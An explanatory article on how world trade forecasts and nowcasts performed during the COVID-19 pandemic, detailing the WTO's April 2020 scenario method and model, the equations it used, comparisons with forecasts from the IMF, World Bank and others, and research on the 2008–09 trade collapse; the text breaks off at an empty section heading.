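# Forecasting world trade during the COVID-19 pandemic: how the forecasts and nowcasts of 2020 and 2021 performed

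## What trade forecasts measure and why nowcasts are needed

A world trade forecast estimates how much trade between countries will grow or shrink, usually over the current calendar year and the next. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which oversees the rules of trade between its members, forecasts trade in goods. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, include trade in their wider economic outlooks.

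On 8 April 2020, the WTO forecast that goods trade would fall by between 13% and 32% that year. It fell by about 5%, then recovered faster than the WTO predicted in its next forecast. Other institutions also forecast trade, some with statistical models that they updated every week. Comparing their results takes care because two trade figures for the same year can measure different things.

### Volume and value, goods and services

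The value of trade is the amount buyers pay, usually measured in US dollars. The volume of trade is the quantity of goods, with price changes removed. Because quantities of different goods, such as cars and barrels of oil, can't be added together, statisticians express volume as the value the goods would have had at the prices of a fixed base year. If the oil price halves and tankers carry as much as before, the value of the oil trade halves but its volume does not change.

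In April 2020 the volume of world goods trade fell by 12.1% from the month before and prices fell by 2.9%, according to CPB (2020), the Dutch government's bureau for economic policy analysis. The dollar value of trade therefore fell by about 14.6%. Changes in volume and value can differ by much more. *WTO says global goods trade growth exceeds expectations in Q1* (2026), a Xinhua report, says that in the first quarter of 2026 trade grew 3.2% by volume and 11% by value from a year earlier.

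The WTO's headline forecasts are for the volume of merchandise trade (goods only), and they average the growth of world exports and world imports. Some companies use "volume" to mean weight instead. IHS Markit (2021), a commercial data provider, estimated that trade fell in 2020 by 5.4% in metric tons and by 7.6% in real value, then compared the tonnage figure with the volume estimates of the WTO, the IMF and the World Bank. That comparison has little meaning, because a ton of iron ore counts as much as a ton of microchips when trade is measured by weight.

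The other big difference is whether a forecast includes services, such as tourism, transport, finance and consulting. The WTO's April 2020 forecast left them out, according to the World Economic Forum's *Coronavirus could reduce world trade by up to a third* (2020), while the headline trade figures of the IMF, the World Bank and the OECD cover goods and services together. Services made up about a quarter of world exports in 2019, at $6.03 trillion compared with $18.89 trillion for goods, according to a WTO release reprinted by Dry Cargo International. If goods trade falls by 5% and services trade by 20%, the combined figure falls by almost 9%. A forecast of a 9% fall would then be about right for total trade but 4 points off for goods.

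Trade in goods and trade in services do not always move together. In 2019 the dollar value of goods exports fell by 3% while that of services exports rose by 2%. In 2026, according to the World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026*, goods volumes are on course to grow by more than 5%, while the conflict in the Middle East has slowed services trade by discouraging travel.

Even specialists mix up measures of trade value and volume. *Global Trade Update* (2020), from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, forecast a decline of around 20% for the year and described this as in line with the WTO's range of 13% to 32%, although UNCTAD's figure was for dollar value and the WTO's was for volume. Because fuel prices were falling steeply, a 20% fall in value was compatible with a considerably smaller fall in volume.

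### The two-month delay

Most economists who follow world trade month by month use the CPB's World Trade Monitor, which covers only goods. The bureau collects monthly figures from 81 countries, which account for almost 96% of world trade, converts them to dollars at common base-year prices, seasonally adjusts them and adds them up (Ebregt, Hendriks and Ligthart, *The CPB World Trade Monitor*, 2024). Each issue appears about two months after the month it covers. The figures for April 2020 came out on 25 June, and the delay is no shorter now, with the September 2026 figures published on 25 November (Morningstar, *World Trade Flows Surge as AI Boost Overwhelms Barriers*, 2026).

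On this timetable, when the WTO published its April 2020 forecast, the Monitor's latest data were for January, before the lockdowns in Europe and North America. Some countries publish the value of their trade quickly, but volume figures take longer, according to the Banque de France, the French central bank. The delay is tolerable in an ordinary year because trade changes little from one month to the next.

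The first published figure is also provisional. Some countries report late, and CPB fills the gaps with estimates. As a last resort, it assumes that a missing country's trade grew at the same rate as its region's. One sign of this problem is that the figures for world exports and world imports, which should be equal, often differ in the latest months. For April 2020, the first estimates showed exports falling 13.4% and imports 10.7%. CPB first estimated that total trade fell 1.4% in March 2020, then revised the fall to 2.4% a month later.

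A *data vintage* is the data as they stood on a given date, before later revisions. An economist who tests a forecasting model on today's revised figures for March 2020 is using information that nobody had in the spring of 2020, so the model will probably look more accurate than it would have been at the time.

### Forecast, nowcast and scenario

A *forecast* is an estimate for a period that is in the future or still under way. In April 2020 the IMF forecast that the volume of trade in goods and services would fall by 11% that year, as BloombergQuint's *Somber IMF Describes the Epic Bind Facing World Economy* reported. In January it had forecast growth of 2.9%. The IMF's forecast includes services and the WTO's does not, so the two are not directly comparable, even though the 11% is close to the optimistic end of the WTO's range.

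A *nowcast* is an estimate of the present or the very recent past, made before the official figure is published. It uses data that are already available, such as customs returns from the countries that report fastest, freight traffic, industrial production and business surveys. UNCTAD's *Global Merchandise Trade Nowcast May 2020* (2020) used the data available on 5 May to estimate that the value of goods trade had fallen by 3.0% in the first quarter and would fall by a further 26.9% in the second. The first quarter was over by then, but its official figures were not yet out. The Banque de France calls an estimate for a past period like this a *backcast*, but UNCTAD counts it as a nowcast. UNCTAD reran its model every week, and its estimate for the first quarter fell at almost every update from late March to early May.

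A *scenario* is a projection that holds only if stated assumptions hold, and it comes without a probability. The WTO's projected falls in trade of 13% and 32% were scenarios. In the optimistic one, social distancing would last about three months and a quick recovery would follow. In the pessimistic one, it would last through 2020, with little recovery in 2021. The WTO (2020), in its methodology paper for the April figures, nevertheless described the result as a trade forecast built on two scenarios, and newspapers reported it as a forecast. The distinction affects how harshly to judge the miss, because a forecast of a 13% to 32% fall is wrong if trade falls by 5%, whereas judging a scenario also requires checking whether its assumptions came true and trade still differed from the projection.

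### Growth rates, levels and baselines

Forecasters nearly always publish growth rates, which are easy to misread after a crash. If trade starts at 100 and falls by 20%, it drops to 80. A 20% rise then adds only 16, bringing it to 96. Trade would have to grow by 25% to get back to 100.

Similar growth rates can imply very different levels of trade, as in the WTO's April 2020 forecasts. The WTO forecast that trade would fall by 13% to 32% in 2020 and rebound by 21% to 24% in 2021. A 32% fall followed by a 24% rebound would leave trade at about 84% of its 2019 level, while a 13% fall followed by a 21% rebound would bring it to about 105%.

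A percentage change also depends on its starting point. Economists who simulate a shock often measure its effect against a *baseline*, the path the economy was expected to follow without the shock. In the WTO's optimistic scenario, gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, was about 5% below the baseline for 2020. Because the baseline included some growth, this was a fall of only about 2.5% from 2019. A reader who confuses the two figures will misjudge the size of the recession by a factor of two.

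### Trade and GDP

Trade forecasts mostly start from GDP, because a country that earns more imports more. The *trade-to-GDP elasticity* is the percentage change in trade that goes with a 1% change in GDP. With an elasticity of 2, a 3% fall in GDP brings a 6% fall in trade, and with an elasticity of 4 it brings a 12% fall. Two forecasters who expect the same fall in GDP can therefore publish very different trade forecasts.

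The elasticity varies from year to year. In 2016 world GDP grew by 2.4% and goods trade by 1.7%, a ratio of about 0.7. In 2017 GDP grew by 3.0% and trade by 4.6%, a ratio of about 1.5. These WTO figures come from *Forecasting and Nowcasting in WTO Statistics* (Nee, 2020), a presentation that a senior WTO economist gave in February 2020. In the financial crisis of 2008–09 the ratio was between 4 and 6.

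The elasticity also depends on how GDP is added up across countries. The IMF and the OECD weight their headline figures by purchasing power, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, while the WTO and the World Bank use market exchange rates. This is according to a note in the WTO's June 2020 release, reprinted in The Business Standard's *Trade falls steeply in first half of 2020*. The WTO prefers market rates because they better reflect what a country can afford to buy abroad. An elasticity estimated with one set of weights does not apply to GDP figures calculated with the other.

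### Measuring how wrong a forecast was

The *outturn* is the figure later reported for what happened, and the *forecast error* is the outturn minus the forecast, in percentage points. A positive error means that trade did better than forecast. UNCTAD's May nowcast for the second quarter of 2020 was −26.9%. UNCTAD's *Global Merchandise Trade Nowcast September 2020* (2020), published in mid-October, reported an outturn of −16.2%, so the error was +10.7 points. A later release of the outturn would give a slightly different error, so it helps to know which release was used.

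To judge a forecaster over several years one needs an average. Simply averaging the errors will not do, because a miss of +3 and a miss of −3 cancel out. The *mean absolute error* drops the signs first:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

The *root mean square error* squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root:

RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n)

The RMSE squares errors before averaging them, so it gives large misses more weight than the MAE does. Errors of +1, −1 and +4 have an MAE of 2 and an RMSE of about 2.4, while errors of +2, −2 and +2 have an MAE and an RMSE of 2. A forecaster whose RMSE is well above the MAE usually makes small errors and occasionally makes a large one.

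### The WTO's forecasting year before 2020

The WTO normally forecast trade twice a year. In April it published preliminary trade statistics for the year just ended and forecasts for the current year and the next. It published an update in early October.

For the April forecast, WTO economists took projections of GDP growth from the IMF, the World Bank, the OECD and similar sources. They estimated each country's or region's imports from its GDP and from prices such as exchange rates and oil prices. They then estimated exports from the import demand of the other countries and regions, added up the results and adjusted some of them by judgement. They published only world and regional totals because the country forecasts were politically sensitive. Their trade data stopped at the last quarter of the previous year, so Nee does not regard the April figure as a true nowcast.

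In October the WTO used a different method. It had quarterly trade volumes up to June by then, and it projected the remaining two quarters mainly from the past behaviour of the quarterly series. It then held the estimate for the current year fixed and forecast the next year from annual data, as in April. WTO staff had worked on time-series models of trade for years. Keck and Raubold (2006), in *Forecasting trade*, reported that their models compared favourably with the IMF's forecasts on measures such as root mean squared error.

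The extra half-year of data helps a forecaster considerably. Annual growth compares the average of a year's four quarters with the average of the previous year's four. The forecaster has data for four of these eight quarters in April and for six by October. Quarterly data also show how the previous year ended, which the annual average hides. In the third quarter of 2018 importers stockpiled goods under the threat of new trade measures, and in the fourth their purchases slumped, so trade entered 2019 from a low point. In October 2019 the WTO cut its forecast for that year's trade growth from 2.6% to 1.2%.

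Nee compared the main forecasters over 2010 to 2017, in percentage points. His presentation uses the name "mean absolute deviation" for the MAE.

| Forecast for the current year | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| WTO, April | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| WTO, October | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| IMF, spring | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| IMF, autumn | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| World Bank, January | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| World Bank, June | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| OECD, May | 1.2 | 1.3 |
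| OECD, November | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the OECD publishes a month after the WTO and the World Bank's January forecast comes three months before the WTO's. But the WTO's April error was six times its October error, and an average error of 1.8 percentage points is large for a series that grew by between 1.7% and 4.6% a year from 2012 to 2018. These errors also come from a fairly calm period, since the comparison starts in 2010 and leaves out the collapse of 2009.

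Between forecasts, the WTO published a Goods Trade Barometer, an index that combines export orders, air freight, container shipping, car sales and production, electronic components and agricultural raw materials. A reading of 100 means trade is on its recent trend. On average, the index led trade by about three months. It served some of the purposes of a nowcast, but it gave a direction and no growth rate, so nobody could check it against actual growth as they could a forecast.

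In April 2020, the GDP projections that the WTO would normally have borrowed as the first step in its forecast did not yet reflect the scale of the pandemic, so its economists had to produce their own.

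## April 2020: how the WTO arrived at a fall of 13% to 32%

At the end of March 2020, economists still disagreed about whether the world economy would shrink that year. Citigroup expected growth of between 0.5% and 1.3%. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, expected anything from no growth to a fall of 1.3%. The OECD had begun the month with scenarios in which the virus hit mainly China and reduced world GDP by 0.5% to 1.5%. But on 27 March it calculated that every month of strict confinement would take 2 percentage points off the year's growth. The IMF and the World Bank had not yet published their spring outlooks.

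Eddy Bekkers, Alexander Keck, Robert Koopman and Coleman Nee collected these estimates in the WTO's methodology paper. They noticed that full economic models estimated smaller losses than simply multiplying the share of the economy under lockdown by the length of the lockdown. By that simple calculation, a month of lockdown reduced annual growth by 3 percentage points in France and 5 in Germany.

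The four economists made their own forecast in two stages. They first fed assumptions about the pandemic into a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model, which simulates many linked countries and industries, to estimate the effect on GDP. They then put those GDP figures into time-series equations, which they had fitted to past data, to forecast trade growth. The CGE model also produced figures for trade, but the WTO did not use them in its forecast.

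### Three lengths of lockdown

Nobody knew how long social distancing would last, so the economists varied its length across scenarios and named each one after the shape of its recovery on a chart.

In the V-shaped scenario, social distancing lasts three months. Warmer weather slows the virus, or doctors find an effective treatment, and the economy recovers quickly. In the U-shaped scenario, social distancing lasts six months, until a treatment arrives or countries find less costly ways of keeping people apart. In the L-shaped scenario, it lasts about a year, until there is a vaccine. Uncertainty spreads, households stop buying expensive goods, and only a quarter of the damage to labour supply disappears in 2021.

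Bekkers and Koopman (2020) later published the CGE work as a journal article, *Simulating the trade effects of the COVID‐19 pandemic*. By the time it appeared online in December 2020, a second wave of infections had begun, and they also interpreted the U-shaped scenario as a W. The model works in whole years, so two three-month lockdowns have the same effect in it as one six-month lockdown.

### How the model works

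The WTO Global Trade Model starts from a large table of who buys what from whom, which the economists condensed to 16 regions and 21 sectors. Equations describe how households, companies and governments respond to prices and incomes. When an economist changes an assumption, such as the cost of shipping, the computer looks for new prices and quantities at which supply again equals demand in every market. A shock in one country changes its imports and exports and so spreads to others, as *The impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the world's major economies* describes using a similar model. The WTO's model is recursive, meaning that it solves one year at a time and starts each year from the previous year's result.

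The WTO's economists acknowledged that a model that assumes balanced markets is an odd choice for a lockdown, which leaves workers idle and shops shut. They chose it because it separates industries, includes the cost of trading, and traces how a closure in one industry affects its suppliers and customers. They also adjusted it so that companies used less of their capacity when households spent less.

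Price changes had little effect on the results. In the L-shaped scenario, the economists cut demand in the worst-hit sectors by 40%, and demand there ended up about 50% lower. Most of the extra fall came from a drop of about 10% in people's incomes, while prices in nearly all sectors moved by only 1% to 3%. The model served mainly to trace in detail how lost spending in one place becomes lost income in another.

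The economists assumed that governments would soften the fall by replacing half of the spending that households cut, which came to 1.7% of world GDP in the V-shaped scenario and 4.5% in the L-shaped one. They also assumed that central banks and governments would prevent a wave of bankruptcies, which the model could not represent.

### The three shocks

The economists imposed three shocks on this model. One was a general loss of *labour supply*. They assumed that 1% of people would fall ill over three months, that working from home would make people 5% less productive, and that parents would stay at home while schools were closed. In the V-shaped scenario, the world lost 3.9% of its labour supply for the year. School closures accounted for 2.5 percentage points of this and working from home for 1.25. Illness and death accounted for just over 0.1 points, because the scenario assumed that lockdowns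 would contain the virus.

Another shock was a fall in *demand and supply in particular sectors*. For restaurants, tourism and recreation, the economists took a figure of 80% from a 2006 US Congressional Budget Office study of a flu pandemic. An 80% fall lasting three months equals a 20% fall over the year. For shops, they doubled the study's figure of 10% because it allowed for people's own caution but not for government orders.

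| Assumed effect in 2020 | V-shaped | U-shaped | L-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism and recreation | −20% | −40% | −40% |
| Retail | −5% | −10% | −15% |
| Durable manufactured goods | 0% | −20% | −40% |
| School closures | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Air cargo prices 70% higher for | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |

The scenarios differ most in their assumptions about demand for durable goods, such as cars and machines. In the V-shaped scenario, people who put off buying a car in the spring buy it before the end of the year, so annual demand does not fall. In the U-shaped scenario, only half of the missed purchases are made later. In the L-shaped scenario, demand falls by 80% for three months and by 40% for another six. The economists conceded that these falls looked large, but pointed out that car sales in China had dropped by 80% in February 2020.

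The remaining shock was a rise in *trade costs*. Passenger jets also carry freight, so the price of air cargo rose when airlines stopped flying, and the economists assumed an increase of 70%. They added three days to goods' transit times for border checks, equivalent to a 2.4% rise in costs over a full year. For services delivered in person, and for equipment that needs a travelling specialist to install it, they took a 22.5% rise from the World Bank's work on the 2014 Ebola outbreak and scaled it down by the share of trade affected. They assumed all these costs would last twice as long as social distancing, because they expected countries to pass the peak of infections at different times and reopen their borders slowly.

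In the V-shaped scenario, the average cost of trading rose by 3.4%, excluding the higher cost of air freight. At a webinar on 24 April, Koopman compared this to raising tariffs by about 40%, since the world's average tariff was about 8%, according to the slides in *The Great Trade Collapse* (2020), by Baldwin, Evenett and colleagues.

### What the model projected

The model's results are deviations from the pre-pandemic baseline.

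| Change against the baseline | V-shaped | U-shaped | L-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 2020 | −4.8% | −9.2% | −11.1% |
| Real exports, 2020 | −8.1% | −16.5% | −20.4% |
| Exports divided by GDP, 2020 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| GDP, 2021 | +4.2% | +8.1% | +2.8% |
| Real exports, 2021 | +5.9% | +13.6% | +5.8% |

The 2021 figures are rebounds from a lower level, so the U-shaped scenario still leaves GDP at only 98.2% of where it started.

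The export figures in this table include services, so they are not comparable with the WTO's published forecast, which covers only goods. The methodology paper also gives results by sector and each sector's share of world trade. The average for the goods sectors, weighted by those shares, is a fall of about 7% in the V-shaped scenario and 19% in the L-shaped one. Trade in services fell further. Exports of accommodation and recreation dropped by 19% even in the V-shaped scenario, while exports of medicines rose by almost 7%.

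Each shock affected trade and GDP differently. Higher trade costs caused 54% of the fall in exports in the V-shaped scenario but only 20% of the fall in GDP. More expensive air cargo alone caused a fifth of the fall in exports but had almost no effect on GDP. The loss of labour reduced GDP slightly more than exports, because much labour-intensive work, such as hairdressing, is not traded internationally.

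In the V-shaped scenario, the shocks to particular sectors mainly hit domestic services, and a 1% fall in GDP from these shocks came with a 1.1% fall in exports. In the L-shaped scenario, people also stopped buying durable goods, and the same fall in GDP came with a 2% fall in exports. Durable goods are heavily traded, so a long crisis was worse for trade than for output.

US exports fell more than those of any other region, by 14.3% in the V-shaped scenario and 33.9% in the L-shaped one, although US GDP fell by about as much as the world's. The United States exports many services and sends a large share of its goods by air, so higher trade costs accounted for 9.4 percentage points of the 14.3% fall.

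### From GDP to trade

For the trade forecast, the WTO kept only the V-shaped and L-shaped scenarios, which it renamed optimistic and pessimistic. It converted the model's deviations from baseline into annual growth rates. World GDP would fall by 2.5% in 2020 in the optimistic scenario and by 8.8% in the pessimistic one.

The economists then estimated the imports of each large economy, and of groups of smaller ones, with a separate equation for each. Imports and GDP both tend to rise over time, and a regression of one rising series on another can find a relationship where there is none. The usual remedy is to work with growth rates, but this throws away information about levels. If two series drift upward together and never stay far apart, statisticians call them *cointegrated*, and the gap between them helps to predict what happens next. Imports and GDP are cointegrated in many of the major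 economies. For those, the WTO could use an autoregressive distributed lag (ADL) equation:

mₜ = α₀ + α₁mₜ₋₁ + β₀yₜ + β₁yₜ₋₁ + η′zₜ + uₜ

Here mₜ and mₜ₋₁ are the country's imports in year t and the year before, and yₜ and yₜ₋₁ are its GDP in the same two years. The list zₜ contains other influences, such as exchange rates and oil prices, and η contains their coefficients. The α's and β's are coefficients that the economists estimate from past data, and uₜ is the part of imports that the equation doesn't explain.

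A little algebra shows what the equation does. Subtracting mₜ₋₁ from both sides and collecting terms gives:

Δmₜ = α₀ + β₀Δyₜ − (1 − α₁)[mₜ₋₁ − θyₜ₋₁] + η′zₜ + uₜ, where θ = (β₀ + β₁) / (1 − α₁)

The symbol Δ means the change from the year before. If imports and GDP are in logarithms, β₀ is the elasticity of imports to GDP within the same year, and θ is the long-run elasticity. The square brackets contain the gap between last year's imports and their normal level relative to GDP, and a fraction 1 − α₁ of that gap closes each year.

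The immediate elasticity can be much larger than the long-run one. For example, if α₁ is 0.5, β₀ is 3 and β₁ is −2.3 (invented numbers, since the WTO did not publish its estimates), the long-run elasticity is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. If GDP falls by 1% and stays there, imports fall by 3% in the first year, are 2.2% below their starting level in the second, and eventually settle 1.4% below it. An equation like this predicts a deep slump in trade when GDP drops suddenly, followed by a partial recovery even if GDP does not recover.

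For economies where imports and GDP were not cointegrated, the WTO used growth rates:

mₜ = α₀ + αᵢmₜ₋ᵢ + β₀yₜ + β₁Δyₜ + η′zₜ + uₜ

In this version, mₜ and yₜ are the percentage growth rates of imports and GDP, mₜ₋ᵢ is import growth i years earlier, where i is usually 1, and Δyₜ is the change in GDP growth from the previous year. World GDP grew by 2.3% in 2019 and fell by 2.5% in the optimistic scenario for 2020, so for the world yₜ is −2.5 and Δyₜ is −4.8. Because the equation includes both terms, a sudden reversal lowers the estimate of imports more than a steady decline at the same rate would.

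The export equation is simpler, because one country's exports are other countries' imports:

xₜ = β₀ + β₁M₁ₜ + β₂M₂ₜ + β₃M₃ₜ + β₄M₄ₜ + β₅M₅ₜ + uₜ

Here xₜ is the growth of the country's exports, and M₁ₜ to M₅ₜ are the growth rates of imports into the WTO's five world regions, taken from the import equations. The β's measure how strongly the country's exports respond to each region's demand. The economists added up the results, weighting each economy by the dollar value of its trade in the previous year. If total world exports and imports still differed, they could scale exports to match imports, because they trusted the import estimates more.

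All of these equations use GDP because GDP forecasts are easy to find. Imports depend more directly on domestic demand (total spending by households, companies and government), but few forecasters project it for every country.

### The published figures

The WTO's press release of 8 April 2020, *Trade set to plunge as COVID-19 pandemic upends global economy*, gave the results for each region as annual percentage changes.

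| | 2019 | Optimistic, 2020 | Optimistic, 2021 | Pessimistic, 2020 | Pessimistic, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World goods trade volume | −0.1 | −12.9 | +21.3 | −31.9 | +24.0 |
| World GDP | +2.3 | −2.5 | +7.4 | −8.8 | +5.9 |
| Exports, North America | +1.0 | −17.1 | +23.7 | −40.9 | +19.3 |
| Exports, Europe | +0.1 | −12.2 | +20.5 | −32.8 | +22.7 |
| Exports, Asia | +0.9 | −13.5 | +24.9 | −36.2 | +36.1 |
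| Exports, other regions | −2.9 | −8.0 | +8.6 | −8.0 | +9.3 |

The other regions are Africa, the Middle East and the former Soviet states outside the Baltic. Their exports fall by 8% in both scenarios, which the WTO attributed to their reliance on energy, for which demand changes little when prices change. Imports fall most in South and Central America, by 22.2% in the optimistic scenario and 43.8% in the pessimistic one.

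The WTO also expected trade to fall more in industries with complex supply chains, especially electronics and cars. The CGE model had also projected this for electronics, but in the V-shaped scenario it projected a fall of only 5.6% in motor vehicle trade, less than the average for all trade, because buyers returned later in the year.

Dividing the fall in trade by the fall in GDP gives about 5 for the optimistic scenario and 3.6 for the pessimistic one. The ratio is higher in the optimistic scenario mostly because the falls are measured from 2019, which leaves out about half of that scenario's loss of GDP and so makes the divisor small. In the CGE model, by contrast, trade was more sensitive to GDP in the more severe crisis.

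Measuring from the baseline removes the distortion. The WTO did not publish its baseline growth rate for trade, but if it was about 2.5%, like GDP growth, the published falls put goods trade 15% below baseline in the optimistic scenario and 34% below it in the pessimistic one. Both falls are about three times the loss of GDP. They are also roughly double the CGE model's own falls in goods trade, 7% and 19%, even though the GDP figures are the same.

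### Why the WTO set aside the model's trade figures

The WTO's economists gave two reasons for this choice. They wanted an estimate consistent with their earlier forecasts, which had always come from equations of this kind. They also thought the elasticity in the CGE model, 1.7 to 1.8, was too low for a recession. In the financial crisis of 2008–09, the elasticity had been between 4 and 6, depending on the data.

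(The methodology paper also quotes an elasticity of 2.1 for the L-shaped scenario. That is the ratio for the 2021 rebound, and the one for 2020 is 1.84.)

In a column for VoxEU, a website where economists write about policy, the WTO's forecasters called the decision a matter of judgement. They said the time-series equations normally do better over short periods, citing tests that Keck and two colleagues published in 2009. In their article, Bekkers and Koopman conceded that such models might predict the short run better, but defended the CGE model as a way to understand how the pandemic affected trade.

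Keeping the same method so that readers could compare one forecast with the next mattered less in April 2020 than in an ordinary year, because the WTO had already replaced its usual source of GDP figures.

The argument from past recessions is more substantial, but a footnote in the methodology paper complicates it. When the economists ran the CGE model with only the L-shaped scenario's collapse in durable goods, they got an elasticity of goods trade to GDP of between 5 and 6. The model could therefore reproduce a slump like that of 2009 if demand fell in the same industries. Its elasticity for the pandemic was lower largely because they assumed that lockdowns would hit other parts of the economy.

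The equations were also estimated on data with few deep recessions. Their main GDP database starts in 1980, which gives about forty annual observations per country. In the WTO's figures, the ratio of world trade growth to world GDP growth was about 6 in 2009, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 in every year from 2011 to 2018 and a long-run average of about 1.4. The equations' estimates of how trade responds to a sudden fall in world GDP therefore depended heavily on 2009, and the pessimistic scenario's 8.8% fall in GDP was far outside anything in the data.

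Koopman himself presented both possibilities within weeks. One of his slides from the 24 April webinar appears to give two ratios for 2020, 1.5 and 5.0, and its legend includes the phrase "higher elasticity scenario".

### Why trade fell so far in 2008–09

World trade fell by about 15% in real terms between the first quarter of 2008 and the first quarter of 2009, roughly four times as much as GDP. Most of the fall came in two quarters, and it hit the large economies at the same time. In *The Great Trade Collapse*, a survey of the research, Bems, Johnson and Yi (2012) concluded that the main cause was that people cut their spending mostly on durable goods. That spending fell by about 30%, while spending on services hardly changed.

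This matters because a country's imports have a different mix from its spending. Leaving aside imported parts and materials, the change in imports is an average of the changes in spending on each kind of product, weighted by that product's share of imports:

change in imports = Σ (share of product s in imports × change in spending on product s)

Suppose a country spends three-quarters of its money on services and a quarter on goods, and imports only goods. If spending on goods falls by 12% and spending on services holds steady, total spending falls by 3% and imports fall by 12%, an elasticity of 4.

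Bems and two co-authors measured how much this effect explained. If spending had fallen evenly across all products within each country, the elasticity of trade to GDP would have been about 1. It rose to 2 when they let spending on goods and services fall by different amounts, and to about 3 when they also separated durable goods from other goods. Three groups of researchers, using different methods, found that changes in spending accounted for 65% to 80% of the collapse. Bems and colleagues caution that about two-thirds of imports are parts and materials. Some of these go into services, so imports follow spending on services more closely than the simple example suggests.

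*Inventories* made the fall steeper. Importers hold large stocks because foreign orders take a long time to arrive and are cheaper to ship in bulk. Suppose a dealer sells 100 imported cars a quarter and likes to keep 150 in stock. When sales drop to 90, the dealer needs only 135 in stock, so it sells 15 cars from the surplus and orders 75. Sales have fallen by 10% and imports by 25%. If sales stay at 90, orders go back up to 90 in the next quarter, so imports rebound even though sales have not. In general, the percentage fall in imports is 1 + I/d times the percentage fall in sales, where I/d is the ratio of stocks to sales. Economists call this amplification the *bullwhip effect*.

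Something like this happened in the American car market, where imports fell about two and a half times as much as sales of imported cars. In *The Great Trade Collapse of 2008-09*, Alessandria, Kaboski and Midrigan (2010) modelled two countries whose companies hold inventories, and the model produced falls in trade about as large as those in that recession and earlier American ones. In later work they attributed up to a fifth of the fall in US imports to inventories. There is little direct evidence outside the car industry. A study of Belgian firms found that the ratio of inventories to sales did not help explain which firms cut their imports, though it could not separate foreign inventories from domestic ones.

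Yilmazkuday (2018), in *The Great Trade Collapse*, found that retail inventories contributed most to the fall and recovery of US imports, followed by protectionist policies, trade in parts and materials, and trade finance. Demand shocks played almost no role. This contradicts the survey by Bems, Johnson and Yi, which found that demand mattered and that protectionism had essentially no effect on total trade.

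*Trade finance* is the credit that covers the gap between shipping goods and receiving payment. The gap is longer for exports than for sales at home, and the risk of not being paid is higher. Exporters were therefore more exposed than other companies when banks cut lending in 2008. Bems, Johnson and Yi considered finance a secondary cause of the fall in trade. The WTO's economists agreed that it was secondary for world trade as a whole, but thought it important for small companies and poor countries.

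### How far 2020 would resemble 2009

The methodology paper allowed for the pandemic to differ from the financial crisis. It argued that social distancing mainly hit services that are not traded across borders, such as restaurants and hairdressers, and that this could soften the fall in trade. In the example of a country that imports only goods, if spending on services falls by 4% and spending on goods holds steady, total spending again falls by 3% but imports do not fall.

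They saw other forces pushing trade down. Trade costs were rising, unlike in 2009, and governments might extend their export bans on medical supplies to other products. The CGE model also left out the bullwhip effect, which by their reading of Alessandria and colleagues could add about 0.4 to the model's elasticity. If the crisis dragged on and households became too frightened to buy durable goods, trade would fall further. On balance they thought the fall could be larger than in their simulations.

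The CGE model could account for these forces because it represented each industry separately. The time-series equations used a single GDP growth rate for each country and year, so a point of GDP lost to closed restaurants reduced estimated imports by as much as a point lost to closed car factories.

The WTO had almost no trade data to check the result against. The best early evidence came from surveys of purchasing managers, in which a reading below 50 means business is shrinking. In March, the index of new export orders fell to 43.3 for manufacturers and 35.5 for service companies.

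The WTO described the scenarios in its press release as explorations of possible paths for the crisis and acknowledged that outcomes "could easily be outside of this range", in either direction. It also warned that the depth of the fall would not determine the speed of the recovery. Trade might fall as far as in the pessimistic scenario and still return close to the optimistic path by 2021 or 2022.

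However, the WTO opened the same release by saying that it expected trade to fall by between 13% and 32%, and said that the decline would probably exceed that of 2008–09. UN News (2020), the United Nations' news service, began its report by saying that trade in goods could fall by as much as a third.

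## From spring to December 2020: other forecasts, incoming data and revisions

Other forecasters expected trade to fall by about 10% to 20% in 2020, so most were closer to the mild end of the WTO's range than to the severe end. They used different methods and were not all forecasting the same thing.

### What other forecasters expected

The IMF published its forecast of an 11% fall in trade on 14 April, six days after the WTO published its own. In June it revised this to a fall of 11.9% (*World Economic Outlook Update*, 2020). By then its economists assumed that social distancing would last into the second half of the year, that company closures would do lasting damage, and that new hygiene rules would make surviving companies less productive. They also assumed that countries where infections had fallen would not go back to strict lockdowns.

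In June, the IMF cut its GDP forecast by much more than its trade forecast. It expected world GDP at market exchange rates to fall by 6.1% instead of 4.2%, a change of 1.9 percentage points, while it lowered its trade forecast by 0.9 points. The ratio of the forecast fall in trade to the forecast fall in GDP dropped from 2.6 to just under 2.

In April, World Bank economists used a CGE model to estimate that the pandemic would leave world GDP 2% below its baseline, or nearly 4% below if containment took longer. In its June outlook, the Bank forecast that world GDP would fall by 5.2% from the year before and trade in goods and services by 13.4%. The OECD forecast in June that trade would fall by 9.5% (Washington International Trade Association, *Recent World Bank and OECD forecasts show deeper 2020 economic contraction*, 2020), assuming no second wave of infections.

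The European Commission's trade department also used a CGE model, but started from GDP forecasts. Its economists raised trade costs in the model until GDP fell by the forecast amount, then used the resulting fall in trade as their estimate. UNCTAD reported it as a 10% to 16% fall in the trade of the EU's 27 members. This method makes the trade figure consistent with the GDP forecast, but it treats everything the pandemic did, including closed restaurants and lost wages, as a rise in trade costs. Higher trade costs reduce trade far more than they reduce output, as the WTO's simulations had found, so the method probably exaggerated the fall in trade.

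In June, UNCTAD forecast a 20% fall in the dollar value of trade in 2020, assuming falls of 5% in the first quarter and 27% in the second, with trade staying below its 2019 level for the rest of the year. Capital Economics, a London consultancy, expected world trade to fall by a fifth.

The WTO disagreed with the IMF and the World Bank mainly about how strongly trade would respond to GDP. In the WTO's optimistic scenario, trade fell about five times as much as GDP. The IMF in April and the World Bank in June both forecast that it would fall 2.6 times as much. The disagreement was wider than these ratios suggest, because the IMF and the World Bank included tourism and other services that the pandemic hit especially hard.

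### Trade month by month

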